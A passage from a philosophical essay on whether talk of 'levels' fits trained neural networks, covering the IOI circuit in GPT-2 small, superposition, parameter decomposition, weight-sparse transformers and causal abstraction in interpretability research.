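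Rabiza shifts from depth to composition. Soon after describing the higher layers of an image classifier, Rabiza writes that its mechanisms form multilevel hierarchies in which lower-level activities are components of higher-level phenomena. This is partly right, because detecting edges is a component of classifying the image. But an edge detector in the first layer is not a component of a face detector in a later one. It sends signals that the face detector eventually uses. The shift is easy to make because the things the detectors represent are often related as part and whole, as an eye is to a face.

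This affects how researchers interpret experiments. Suppose that disabling an edge detector stops a face detector from activating. Someone who thinks earlier layers are parts of later ones might conclude that the edge detector is part of the face detector, when it is only one of its inputs. Craver (2019), in *Levels of mechanisms*, classifies levels of processing as causal levels, which are ordered by what acts on what. If we confuse them with levels of mechanisms, an ordinary signal from one layer to the next looks like a puzzling case of causation between levels.

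Holtzman and Tan start with Marr's levels, but then say that prompting and editing activations intervene at "different levels of the system". A prompt is an input, so it comes at the beginning of a causal chain, not at the top of a hierarchy. The wording makes it seem that prompts can tell us only about the computation, because both are "high", and that editing activations can tell us only about the implementation.

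In one of Holtzman and Tan's own examples, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used prompts alone to learn something about a language model's algorithm. They tested the model on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The model did well with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, and much worse with others. A model that followed a general rule for shifting letters would presumably do about as well with any number. Holtzman and Tan do allow for this kind of result when they say that both methods can reveal algorithms.

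Williams and colleagues shift between senses of "level" more subtly, moving between levels of organization, analysis, description and mechanism in a single paragraph. They use nested mechanisms, such as a neuron's firing and the ion channels that explain it, to question whether a network has one true decomposition. Nesting alone doesn't support that doubt, because cells and their channels belong to the same decomposition. Two conflicting lists of features for the same activations would be better evidence.

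### Which uses the skeptics' arguments address

None of the skeptics was writing about trained networks, so applying their arguments here means extending them.

The skeptical objections apply most clearly to levels of mechanism, since both Eronen's dilemma and Dewhurst and Isaac's argument about neurons and fields are about them. Anyone who says that all the heads in a network form a level of mechanism has to answer these objections or follow Craver in giving up on "same level".

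Eronen's dilemma doesn't apply to Marr's levels, because an algorithm isn't a component of a computation. It doesn't apply to depth either, because depth has a good rule for when two things are on the same level. Nor does it apply to fineness or abstraction, because a finer feature isn't part of a coarser one and a detailed model isn't part of a simple one.

Potochnik's arguments apply more widely, and she addresses abstraction directly. She argues that it gives no general way to compare two descriptions. This seems right for models of networks, and it applies to the fineness of features for the same reason. It is a problem for people who want to place every model or feature on a single scale, but not for those who only want to compare two models of the same network.

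Her point that different orderings rarely line up is relevant to all five uses of "level", including Marr's levels and depth. It is a reason not to assume, without checking, that later layers represent more abstract things or that computational questions are about bigger things. It is not an objection to asking what a network computes or to counting its layers.

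## Do the parts of a network form compositional levels?

Living things are hard to sort into levels partly because they are irregular. Some animals have no organs, and some tissues contain loose molecules. GPT-2 small is far more regular because engineers gave every layer the same kinds and numbers of parts. But the engineers designed only the architecture, and training determined what the parts do. Nothing in training makes the functions follow the architecture's divisions.

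### The architecture

GPT-2 small comes close to meeting the conditions that Oppenheim and Putnam set for a list of levels. The network divides into layers, the layers into blocks, and the blocks into heads or neurons. The main exception is the table that holds a vector for every token in the vocabulary. It belongs to no layer but contains about 38.6 million of the model's 124 million parameters. Loose molecules are a similar exception in an ecosystem, but biologists keep finding new exceptions, whereas a transformer has only a few.

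The architecture has a workable criterion for whether two parts are at the same level. Any two heads are the same kind of part, have the same size, and are the same number of steps below the whole network. These three tests often give different answers in biology, and they can here too. A head and a neuron are both one step below a block, but a head has 196,608 weights and a neuron only about 1,500. The criterion therefore has to include kind as well as number of steps, and it then gives a clear answer every time.

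We can still divide the network in more than one way. Programs usually store the query matrices of all the heads in a layer as one large matrix, in which each head has its own slice. We can divide an attention block into heads and then each head into its matrices, or we can divide the block into large matrices and then each of those into slices for the heads. A head and the large query matrix share a slice, but neither is part of the other.

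These levels are real enough, but they mostly explain limits on what the network can do. In GPT-2 small, each head's value matrix maps the residual stream's 768 dimensions down to 64, and its output matrix maps those 64 back to 768, so no head can read from or write to more than 64 dimensions of the stream at once. But a copy of the model with random weights has the same levels and produces gibberish, so the levels can't explain why the trained model does better.

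To explain that, researchers need components in Craver's sense, meaning parts whose activity contributes to something the network does. Williams and colleagues note that neurons, heads and single parameters often fail to match meaningful functions. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) call depth an implementation choice, since engineers can sometimes rewrite a computation to use fewer or more layers. They want explanations to be *compositional*, so that what the whole does follows from what the parts do and how they connect. Such explanations need parts and a structure, but the structure needn't consist of layers.

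### The indirect object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to find all the attention heads behind one learned function in GPT-2 small, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". One simple way to do this is to list the names, cross out any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model scored the right name higher than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56 in logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities.

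The researchers traced the circuit with *path patching*, a refinement of activation patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along chosen routes to chosen receivers. The rest of the network still received the original output. They started at the end, looking for heads that directly affect the final scores, and then looked for heads that affect those heads. They found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes:

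| Class | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token Heads | Look back from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction Heads | Do the same job, using what the Previous Token Heads wrote |
| S-Inhibition Heads | Bring this information to the end of the sentence and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
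| Name Mover Heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | Copy the name when the ordinary Name Movers are out of action |

Each head belongs to the circuit only at particular positions in the sentence. The circuit contains 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position.

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit in three ways. For *faithfulness*, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, and left the MLP blocks unchanged. The right name kept 87% of its lead. For *completeness*, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether performance fell equally in both. The circuit did well when they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time, but a deliberate search found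 sets of heads for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. For *minimality*, they checked whether every head made a difference in some setting, and found that each did, though for some the difference was only about 1% of the lead.

The model's redundancy makes it hard to say which heads belong to the circuit. When the researchers knocked out all three Name Movers, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers added eight of these other heads to the circuit as backups.

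Later researchers found that the 87% depends heavily on the details of the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, cut the connections outside the circuit instead of removing whole heads, which fits the original hypothesis better. The median score rose well above 100%, so the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores also varied widely from sentence to sentence. Miller and colleagues argue that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once somebody specifies how to remove everything else. For instance, replacing heads with their average outputs preserves the information that some name should come next, so the parts of the model that compute this don't count as part of the circuit.

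The circuit also reproduces the model's correct answers much more reliably than its mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested it on 26,000 new prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 225 wrong. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.34% of the prompts that the model got right, but gave the same wrong answer on only 14.2% of the others. Adding 63 more combinations of head and position to the circuit raised the second figure to 75.1% and lowered the first only slightly, to 98.93%.

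Some of the added heads carry information about the object that John gives away. Zhang and colleagues replaced this information with what the same heads carry when the object is a "snack", without changing the prompt. This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced.

Craver could accept all this, since something is a component only relative to what the whole does. "Naming the right person" and "naming whoever GPT-2 small names" are different activities, and the second has more components. But the circuit doesn't fit anywhere in the list of architectural levels, which runs from network to layer to block to head. Two of the Name Movers are in layer 9 and the third is in layer 10, which also contains a Negative Name Mover that works against them. The circuit neither fits within a single layer nor includes a whole one.

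### Two heads and a matrix

Eronen's dilemma was that levels of mechanism either put a part at the same level as things that contain similar parts or put parts that plainly belong together at different levels. He made the argument about the retina, but it applies to the IOI circuit with little change. Let M be the circuit, C1 a Duplicate Token Head and C2 an S-Inhibition Head. Let S1 be the value-output matrix of C1, which determines what C1 copies once it has found the first "John". C1 and C2 are components of M and neither is a component of the other, so Craver's old rule puts them at the same level.

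S1 is a component of M in much the same way as the sodium channel was a component of the retina's mechanism, even though the numbers in the matrix never change while the model runs. Craver's account ranks parts together with what they do, and what the matrix passes on changes with the sentence. If "John" comes first instead of second, the matrix passes on a different position. If a researcher sets the matrix to zero, the S-Inhibition Heads lose one source of information, although the Induction Heads may partly make up for it. S1 isn't a component of C2, or C2 of S1, so the rule puts one head's matrix at the same level as another whole head. By transitivity, S1 is then also at the same level as C1, which contains it.

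Counting only direct components removes the contradiction, since S1 is a direct component of C1 and not of M. But C2 has a value-output matrix of its own, S2, and now S1 and S2 share no level because they belong to different heads. They are the same kind of matrix and have the same dimensions. They also interact. Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition Heads don't attend to the first "John" directly, but get its position from what earlier heads wrote at the second "John". Let $x$ be the vector that C1 reads at the first "John", let $a$ be the weight that C1 gives to that position, and let $b$ be the weight that C2 gives to the second "John". Leaving out normalization and the MLP blocks, this route adds

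$$ab\, x\, S_1 S_2$$

to the residual stream at the end of the sentence. One matrix acts directly on the output of the other, just as glutamate from one cell in the retina binds to a receptor on the next.

A defender of levels might go back to counting steps, which works for the architecture. Every value-output matrix is one step below a head, and every head is the same number of steps below the network. But the steps below the circuit are less regular. A Duplicate Token Head detects the repeated name by itself, while an Induction Head detects it only together with a Previous Token Head in an earlier layer. If that pair counts as a mechanism for detecting repetition, the Induction Head is two steps below M and the Duplicate Token Head is one step below. Otherwise, both are one step below. As with the hydrogen in cell membranes, the number of steps depends on which intermediate wholes researchers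 choose to recognize.

So the uniform architecture doesn't make the learned functions uniform. We can say that both heads are in the "level of heads", but this describes where the engineers put them rather than their place in the mechanism for indirect object identification (IOI).

### Features that share neurons

Craver's own solution is to stop asking which things are at the same level and keep only the nesting. In a network, the matrix is part of the head and the head is part of the circuit. Superposition makes the nesting harder to defend once we include features.

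Suppose that a layer has four neurons, and that each feature switches on a different pair of them. There are six pairs, so the four neurons can represent six features, and each neuron serves three of them. This works as long as only one feature is active at a time. But suppose French uses neurons 1 and 2, legal language uses 3 and 4, German uses 1 and 3, and poetry uses 2 and 4. Then a French contract and a German poem both switch on all four neurons. Real networks have many more neurons and can use less ambiguous patterns, but they share neurons among features in the same way.

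Neuron 1 contributes as much to the German feature as to the French one, and the French feature also needs neuron 2. So neuron 1 isn't part of the French feature alone, and the French feature isn't part of neuron 1. Composition is still possible, since a wall between two rooms is part of both, and composition only requires that the rooms not be parts of the wall. But this sharing rules out a simpler hierarchy in which every part belongs to exactly one whole on the next level up. The features also aren't the nearly independent modules that Simon expected, since damage to one neuron affects three features at once.

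A more awkward problem is that researchers break neurons down into features as readily as they break features down into neurons. They describe the French feature as a pattern across neurons 1 and 2, but they also describe the activation of neuron 1 as the sum of contributions from the French feature, the German feature and a third feature. If both descriptions were about composition, neuron 1 and the French feature would each be part of the other.

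Williams and colleagues distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, the thing inside the network that does the representing, from its *content*, which is what the vehicle represents. The vehicle for French is a pattern of activity that includes the activity of neuron 1. The content is that the text is in French, which is a fact about the text and isn't made of neurons. Saying that neuron 1's activation is partly due to French and partly due to German attributes shares of a number to its contributors, but it doesn't make the features parts of the neuron.

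So nesting holds only between patterns and the activities that make them up, and the patterns overlap heavily. How much this resembles Potochnik and McGill's complex realization depends on whether we mean the vehicle or the content. The fish's camouflage depended on many unlike things, including the leaves around it. A feature's vehicle is much more uniform, since its parts can all be neurons in one layer. But whether the pattern represents French also depends on things outside the layer, such as the texts that produce it and what later layers do with it. As with camouflage, we can't tell whether a pattern represents French by examining its parts alone.

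### Better units from the weights

Heads and neurons may be the wrong units. If so, researchers might find better ones that nest cleanly, and the overlap would result from how they had divided the network. Some evidence suggests that different units can lead to similar functional divisions. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes the IOI task using features from sparse autoencoders, and the features match four of Wang and colleagues' classes of head. Wimsatt took this kind of agreement between methods as a sign of reality. But a match between two descriptions of the circuit doesn't make the features parts of the heads.

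*Parameter decomposition* looks for new units in the weights instead of the activations. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), each weight matrix $W$ becomes a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input, $v_c$, and writes one direction to its output, $u_c$. Subcomponents that tend to act together form larger components, which may span several matrices.

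In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) developed this method further and applied it to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Training pushes the subcomponents to add up to the original weights and to be simple, and it pushes down the number needed for any one token. A second network learns to predict which ones are needed. The researchers also require the output to stay the same when they remove any combination of unneeded subcomponents, and they search for the combinations that change the output most.

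This last requirement is the one that matters for nesting, because it should let local explanations combine into larger ones. If one set of subcomponents explains the model's output on one text and a second set explains its output on another, the two sets together should still produce both outputs. Without this requirement, a decomposition could just memorize the training texts, with one subcomponent for each.

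Bushnaq and colleagues divided 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which the model uses about 10,000. It needs an average of 205 for a given token, or 2.1% of those in use. Many have a recognizable role, such as responding to the word "it" or to words for times and places. The number in use barely changed when the researchers allowed more subcomponents, which suggests that it isn't just a result of their settings.

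These units don't fit inside individual attention heads. In the second layer, which the researchers studied most closely, every subcomponent of the query and key matrices is spread over more than one head. One query-key pair makes the model attend to recent tokens. When the researchers removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens collapsed in all the heads that had strongly attended to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on this attention. One head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so a researcher looking only for a "previous token head" would have found it but missed that several other heads also contribute to this behavior.

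If this is right, heads are parts of the architecture that often aren't components of the learned mechanism. The functional units span multiple heads, as the large query matrix does. A description of the IOI circuit in these terms might also look different, since Wang and colleagues assumed that its parts were whole heads.

Subcomponents may not be the parts that skeptics said were missing. They overlap completely, because each one can contribute to every number in its matrix. A matrix can also be divided into such parts in more than one way, just as 12 is both 5 plus 7 and 6 plus 6. A division has better support than the alternatives if researchers can remove its parts separately and see the effects they predicted. The subcomponents don't fully pass this test yet. When researchers searched for a harmful combination to remove, the model's output had moved by 0.83 after 20 steps and by 40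 after 320, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probabilities. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness to such searches may not be desirable, because a search can exploit faint interference from parts that hardly matter, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

The subcomponents also leave something out. When the model ran on only those that the second network marked as necessary, it predicted text about as well as the original model had after 12% of its training. Grouping subcomponents into larger components, which any hierarchy would need, is the least developed part of the work. The researchers seldom did this, because the subcomponents were easy enough to interpret without it, and they didn't tune the method carefully. It groups subcomponents that are active on the same token, so it can miss mechanisms whose parts work at different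 positions, such as the IOI circuit.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) takes a slightly different view of the units, treating a component as a piece of a matrix together with what it reads, what it writes and the circumstances in which it matters. This is closer to Craver's view that components are parts engaged in some activity. It also makes the units less like fixed building blocks, since the same piece of the matrix can be a working component on one token and idle on the next.

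Even a perfect decomposition would not establish levels in the sense Eronen attacks. All subcomponents share a simple form, so we could put them on one level, but they share it because the method allows only matrices of that form. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this restriction as a stand-in for computational simplicity, which nobody yet knows how to measure in general. If they had allowed slightly more complicated subcomponents, the bottom level would have had different members.

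### Networks trained to have few connections

Researchers can train a network to have clean parts instead of looking for them in an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each part connects to only a few others. They looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of several simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predict text about as well. Removing only the few parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task. The circuits were therefore necessary as well as sufficient, whereas removing all three Name Movers from GPT-2 small hardly reduced its performance.

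Single weights can be meaningful in weight-sparse models too. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have their own explanation, while most weights in dense models don't. One difficulty is that a single weight in a dense model can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

This is the best evidence that functions in a network can nest cleanly. A small circuit with few outside connections is close to one of Hora's sub-assemblies, the stable units in Simon's parable. But researchers trained these networks to be this way. The evidence shows that heavy overlap isn't inevitable in a transformer, but not how much overlap there is in GPT-2 small or in the much larger models that people use. It also doesn't provide a criterion for when two parts are at the same level, because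 two small circuits can each have neatly nested parts even if nothing determines which parts of one are level with which parts of the other.

Gao and colleagues connected the two kinds of network by training some sparse models together with *bridges*, which convert the activations of an existing dense model into those of the sparse one and back. A model that mixes sparse and dense layers can then still predict text well. A researcher can also use a bridge to find the pattern in the dense model that corresponds to a part of the sparse model. But the pattern may be less self-contained than that part, and it may be spread over neurons that have many other uses.

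## Does causal abstraction need levels, or only maps between models?

Causal abstraction relates two models, as a bridge between a dense and a sparse network does, but the second model can be a short algorithm that a researcher wrote. Interventions on the two must have matching effects. Researchers call the network the low-level model and the algorithm the high-level one, as if each described a level of the network, but the definition refers only to models and the maps between them.

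### Two models and a map

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents the theory as a foundation for interpretability. The theory starts from *causal models*, which consist of variables, the values each variable can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that sets its value from the values of other variables. A neural network is a causal model with its activations as variables. An algorithm is also a causal model, with its inputs, intermediate results and output as variables. To intervene on a variable, we replace its mechanism with a chosen value and run the rest of the model as usual.

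Let $L$ be the low-level model and $H$ the high-level one. Write $\text{Run}(L)$ for the values of all the variables after running $L$, and $L_i$ for $L$ under the intervention $i$. There are two maps. The first, $\tau$, turns states of $L$ into states of $H$, and the second, $\omega$, turns interventions on $L$ into interventions on $H$. Then $H$ is an *exact transformation* of $L$ if

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

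for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ translates. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the algorithm. Both routes have to end in the same place. The maps may leave some of the network's states and interventions untranslated, but they must cover every state of the algorithm and every intervention on it that we want to consider.

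*Constructive abstraction* is stricter because each high-level variable has to summarize its own cluster of low-level variables. The clusters can't overlap, though some low-level variables may belong to none. Geiger and colleagues break constructive abstraction down into three operations: removing the variables outside the clusters, merging each cluster into one variable, and merging values that the high-level model doesn't distinguish.

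To test whether an algorithm abstracts a network, researchers use *interchange interventions*. They patch activations from the network's run on a *source* input into its run on a *base* input, make the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and compare the two outputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps for which the outputs agree. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing, and the measure is how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

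Interchange interventions use only values that the network produces on some real input, so they partly meet Craver, Glennan and Povich's requirement that experimenters not push a neuron outside its normal range. But there may be no input that would produce the combination of swapped and unswapped activations.

### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network copies three inputs, $x$, $y$ and $z$, into three hidden units, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, and outputs their sum. It has two high-level models. The S-model computes $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$. The T-model computes $T = y + z$ and then adds $x$. The cluster for $S$ is $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the cluster for $T$ is $h_2$ and $h_3$. Each variable's value is the sum of the units in its cluster.

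Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 7):

| Variable swapped | High-level model | Hidden units after the swap | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S$, from 3 to 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 4, 5, 3 | 12 |
| $T$, from 5 to 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 | 1, 5, 7 | 13 |

The network matches both models, and would with any other numbers. If $x'$ and $y'$ are the source values, swapping $S$ gives $(x' + y') + z$ in the S-model, which is also the sum of the network's hidden units after the swap. The same reasoning works for $T$.

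Many other summaries fail. Suppose a model records only whether $x + y$ is greater than 5, and then works out the total from that and $z$. It represents the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 3) identically, but their totals are 6 and 7, so it can't give the right total for both. A model that records only whether each number is odd or even does work, because whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether each number added is odd or even.

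The network adds all three numbers in one step, and no unit holds $x + y$ or $y + z$, so it would be strange to ask which of the two sums it really computes along the way. We also can't combine the two models into a single constructive abstraction containing both $S$ and $T$, because both clusters would have to include $h_2$.

### An order without layers

Neither of these high-level models abstracts the other. If the T-model abstracted the S-model, we could compute $T$ from the S-model's values at that stage, $S$ and $z$. But the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both give $S = 3$ and $z = 3$, while $T$ is 5 for the first and 4 for the second. Similarly, the S-model doesn't abstract the T-model, because (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) give the same $x$ and $T$ but different values of $S$. Both models do abstract the network, though, and a third model with only the inputs and the total abstracts them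 both.

Abstractions can also be chained. If assembly code abstracts the hardware it runs on, and a program abstracts the assembly code, then the program abstracts the hardware too. "Higher than" is therefore a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs of models and leaves others unranked.

We shouldn't say that the S-model and the T-model are on the same level just because neither is higher. Eronen's argument about rods and cones shows why, although he was writing about the components of mechanisms, not about models. Take a version of the S-model that records only whether each number is odd or even. This odd-even model abstracts the S-model, so it is higher. But it is unranked relative to the T-model, because $x$ and $T$ don't determine whether $x + y$ is odd, and oddness alone doesn't determine the value of $T$. If "unranked" meant "on the same level", the T-model would be on the same level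 as both the S-model and the odd-even model. Those two would then be on the same level as each other, even though the odd-even model is higher.

Counting steps up from the network doesn't help much either. We can get from the network to the S-model in one step, or in three if we count dropping $h_3$, merging $h_1$ with $h_2$, and merging all pairs with the same sum as separate steps.

Causal abstraction relates descriptions to each other, not parts to wholes, so the case against compositional levels doesn't apply to it directly. But Potochnik's conclusion that composition gives us nests rather than levels carries over. The S-model and its odd-even version belong to one nest of models, and the T-model belongs to another. We can call one model higher than another whenever a suitable map connects them, but to speak of *the* algorithmic level of a network, we would need some reason to place models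 from different nests at the same level.

### Levels defined by maps

One might reply that levels need only form a partial order, which is roughly the view Christian List defends in *Levels: Descriptive, Explanatory, and Ontological* (2019). List is responding to Jaegwon Kim, who suspected that talk of levels might be only a metaphor but challenged philosophers to make sense of it.

List defines a *system of levels* as a collection of levels and maps between them. A map from level A to level B means that the facts at A determine the facts at B. He requires that maps can be chained, that each level has a trivial map to itself, and that there is at most one map from any level to another. B is higher than A if there is a map from A to B but none from B to A.

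His simplest example is *levels of grain*. Each way of sorting a set of possibilities into groups, ignoring differences within a group, is a level. One level is higher than another if its groups are unions of the other's groups. In the adding network, the S-model groups hidden states that have the same $h_1 + h_2$ and the same $h_3$, while the T-model groups those that have the same $h_1$ and the same $h_2 + h_3$. Neither model's groups are unions of the other's, so neither level is higher than the other. Sorting states by their total gives a level higher than both.

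List says that his framework can equally describe "domains" or "subject matters", such as demography and climate, which needn't come in any order. He also gives a modest sense in which two variables can share a level, namely that they belong to the same description, as $S$ and $z$ belong to the S-model. This doesn't bring back layers, because the same variable can belong to many descriptions. The input $z$, for example, is in the S-model, the T-model and the network.

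In 2008, Luciano Floridi made a related case for *levels of abstraction*, which he defined as sets of observables, meaning variables with a stated type and interpretation. Someone tasting a wine and someone buying it use different observables, and neither set has to be higher than the other. Floridi defended these levels as a method of analysis, not as a claim that reality comes in levels.

I think the skeptics could accept nearly all of this.

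The framework has a clear rule for what counts as higher, and it doesn't require nature to have layers. It leaves open whether the levels in our descriptions match anything in the world. Heil, in *Levels of reality*, argues that people came to believe in levels of being because they assumed they could read features of the world off our descriptions of it. List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, treats this match as a further question, which the framework helps to state. *Levels Worth Having*, a chapter about physics, likewise holds that very weak accounts of levels don't support claims about what exists, and looks for a stronger account in the way physicists change variables between theories.

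Networks also pose a problem for List's requirement that there be at most one map between two levels. If the adding network had a second hidden layer that copied the first, we could locate $S$ in either layer, so two maps would lead from the network to the same algorithm. List could answer that each map sorts the network's states differently and so defines its own level. But then a network has as many levels as there are maps, and there may be a great many.

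### Directions instead of neurons

Trained networks seldom keep each high-level variable in its own cluster of neurons. A standard test case is the *hierarchical equality* task, in which the network receives two pairs of objects and has to answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then checks whether the two results are the same.

Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to carry out this algorithm on three shapes. There are 81 possible inputs, so that gives 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources when swapping both comparisons at once. The network and the algorithm agreed every time. But when researchers trained a network on the task in the ordinary way, they couldn't find clusters of neurons that matched the two comparisons. They succeeded only after rotating the space of activations.

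Rotating the coordinates can separate variables that are mixed across neurons. Suppose two neurons store two numbers along axes tilted 20 degrees from the neurons' own axes. Each neuron then holds a mixture of the numbers, so changing one neuron disturbs both. In the tilted coordinates, the numbers are separate, and we can swap one without changing the other. In a *distributed* interchange intervention, researchers convert the activations to new coordinates, swap some of the coordinate values, and convert back. A method called distributed alignment search finds the rotation by gradient descent, adjusting it until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

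A rotation is one kind of *translation*, a redescription of a model in new variables that loses no information. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network, where the translation comes from a specified class.

The choice of which class of translations to allow makes a big difference, even for the adding network. If we describe its hidden layer by $h_1 - h_2$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, the network implements another algorithm, which computes $D = x - y$ and then adds $2y + z$. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (9, 5, 7), swapping $D$ gives 4 + 4 + 3 = 11. To make the same swap in the network, we keep $h_2$ at 2 and set $h_1$ to 6, so that their difference is 4. The output is then 6 + 2 + 3 = 11. The match holds for all inputs,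 although it seems odd to say that a network which only adds is computing a difference. If we allowed only rotations, we would reject this algorithm and keep the S-model and the T-model, but if we allowed any linear translation, we would have to accept all three.

### Counting the explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit a single network, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. The first had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An explanation had to specify which logic gates the network uses to compute XOR and where in the network they are.

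They tried the two strategies that interpretability researchers use. One starts with the network. They listed every subnetwork, ran each on its own, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, and found an average of about 536 per circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations of one tiny network.

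The other strategy starts with an algorithm and uses interchange interventions to look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms this way. Both fit perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

The researchers then trained many more networks on various logic gates. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy, and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between algorithm and network, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

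We can't dismiss these explanations as descriptions of the same thing at different levels of abstraction, because Méloux and colleagues held fixed both the behavior to explain and the way of simplifying it. Explanations would therefore conflict if they named different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. The S-model and the T-model also conflict in this sense.

These counts may be less informative about large networks. XOR has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, so few experiments could rule an explanation out. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that richer tasks rule more of them out. But in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, a search of just the last few layers found 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody has shown that the problem goes away in language models,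 where an exhaustive search is impossible.

### Maps with no restrictions

Méloux and colleagues matched gates to neurons, which is a fairly strict way of relating an algorithm to a network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers allow any reversible map within each layer, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it, given some fairly mild assumptions:

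- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and has enough layers, for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in order.

Roughly, the proof works because each hidden state identifies the input that produced it. A sufficiently complicated map can look up what the algorithm's variables would be for that input and treat them as if the network had stored them separately. When someone swaps one of these variables, the map picks a hidden state that leads to the output the algorithm would give. The theorem covers only swaps that use values from real inputs, but these are the swaps researchers make.

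Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find such maps. On hierarchical equality, they compared rotations with maps that were small reversible neural networks. With rotations, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the two comparisons are no longer separate there. With the more powerful maps, accuracy did not drop, and it exceeded 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

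They then tested Pythia language models on indirect object identification, the task of naming Mary after "John gave a drink to". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the powerful maps fit the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. They also fit it almost perfectly to the largest model at every stage of training, although that model began to master the task only after about 3,000 steps. The fit of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely.

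A model with random weights has no procedure for finding indirect objects, so the map must be performing much of the computation. Two other results support this reading. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in the map's training data. In the hierarchical equality task, even the powerful maps stayed near 50% accuracy for an algorithm that first copies one of the objects. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it or that it will work on new inputs.

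### Which abstractions are real?

Hilary Putnam, who had helped devise the six layers thirty years earlier, raised this problem in 1988. He argued that claims about what a system computes are trivial under a simple mapping account of computation, and John Searle made a similar argument soon afterwards. David Chalmers and others replied that a system implements a computation only if its parts have the right causal structure. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a stronger version of the old argument because the trivial result holds even when that requirement is met.

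Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and are inclined to say that the network implements all of these algorithms, since the maps give us perfect control over the network in principle. But they argue that not every true claim of this kind explains much, because we usually want to know what a system will do in cases we haven't observed. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing the pairs and then comparing the answers, we can predict that the child will also manage with arrows pointing up and down. We can't make such a prediction from a map that works only for the inputs used to find it.

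This reply is sensible, but it changes what a claim about levels means. Whether the S-model abstracts the adding network under a given map does not depend on anyone's interests. But the network has many true abstractions, and which ones deserve attention depends partly on what we want to predict. So does any list of the network's "levels" that includes only those abstractions.

A realist could try to narrow the options without appealing to anyone's interests, by allowing only the kinds of operation the network itself uses. This gives linear maps some independent support in transformers, where heads and neurons begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. The support isn't conclusive, because Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length, and a linear map can't separate identity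 from position. They knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable in a non-linear way.

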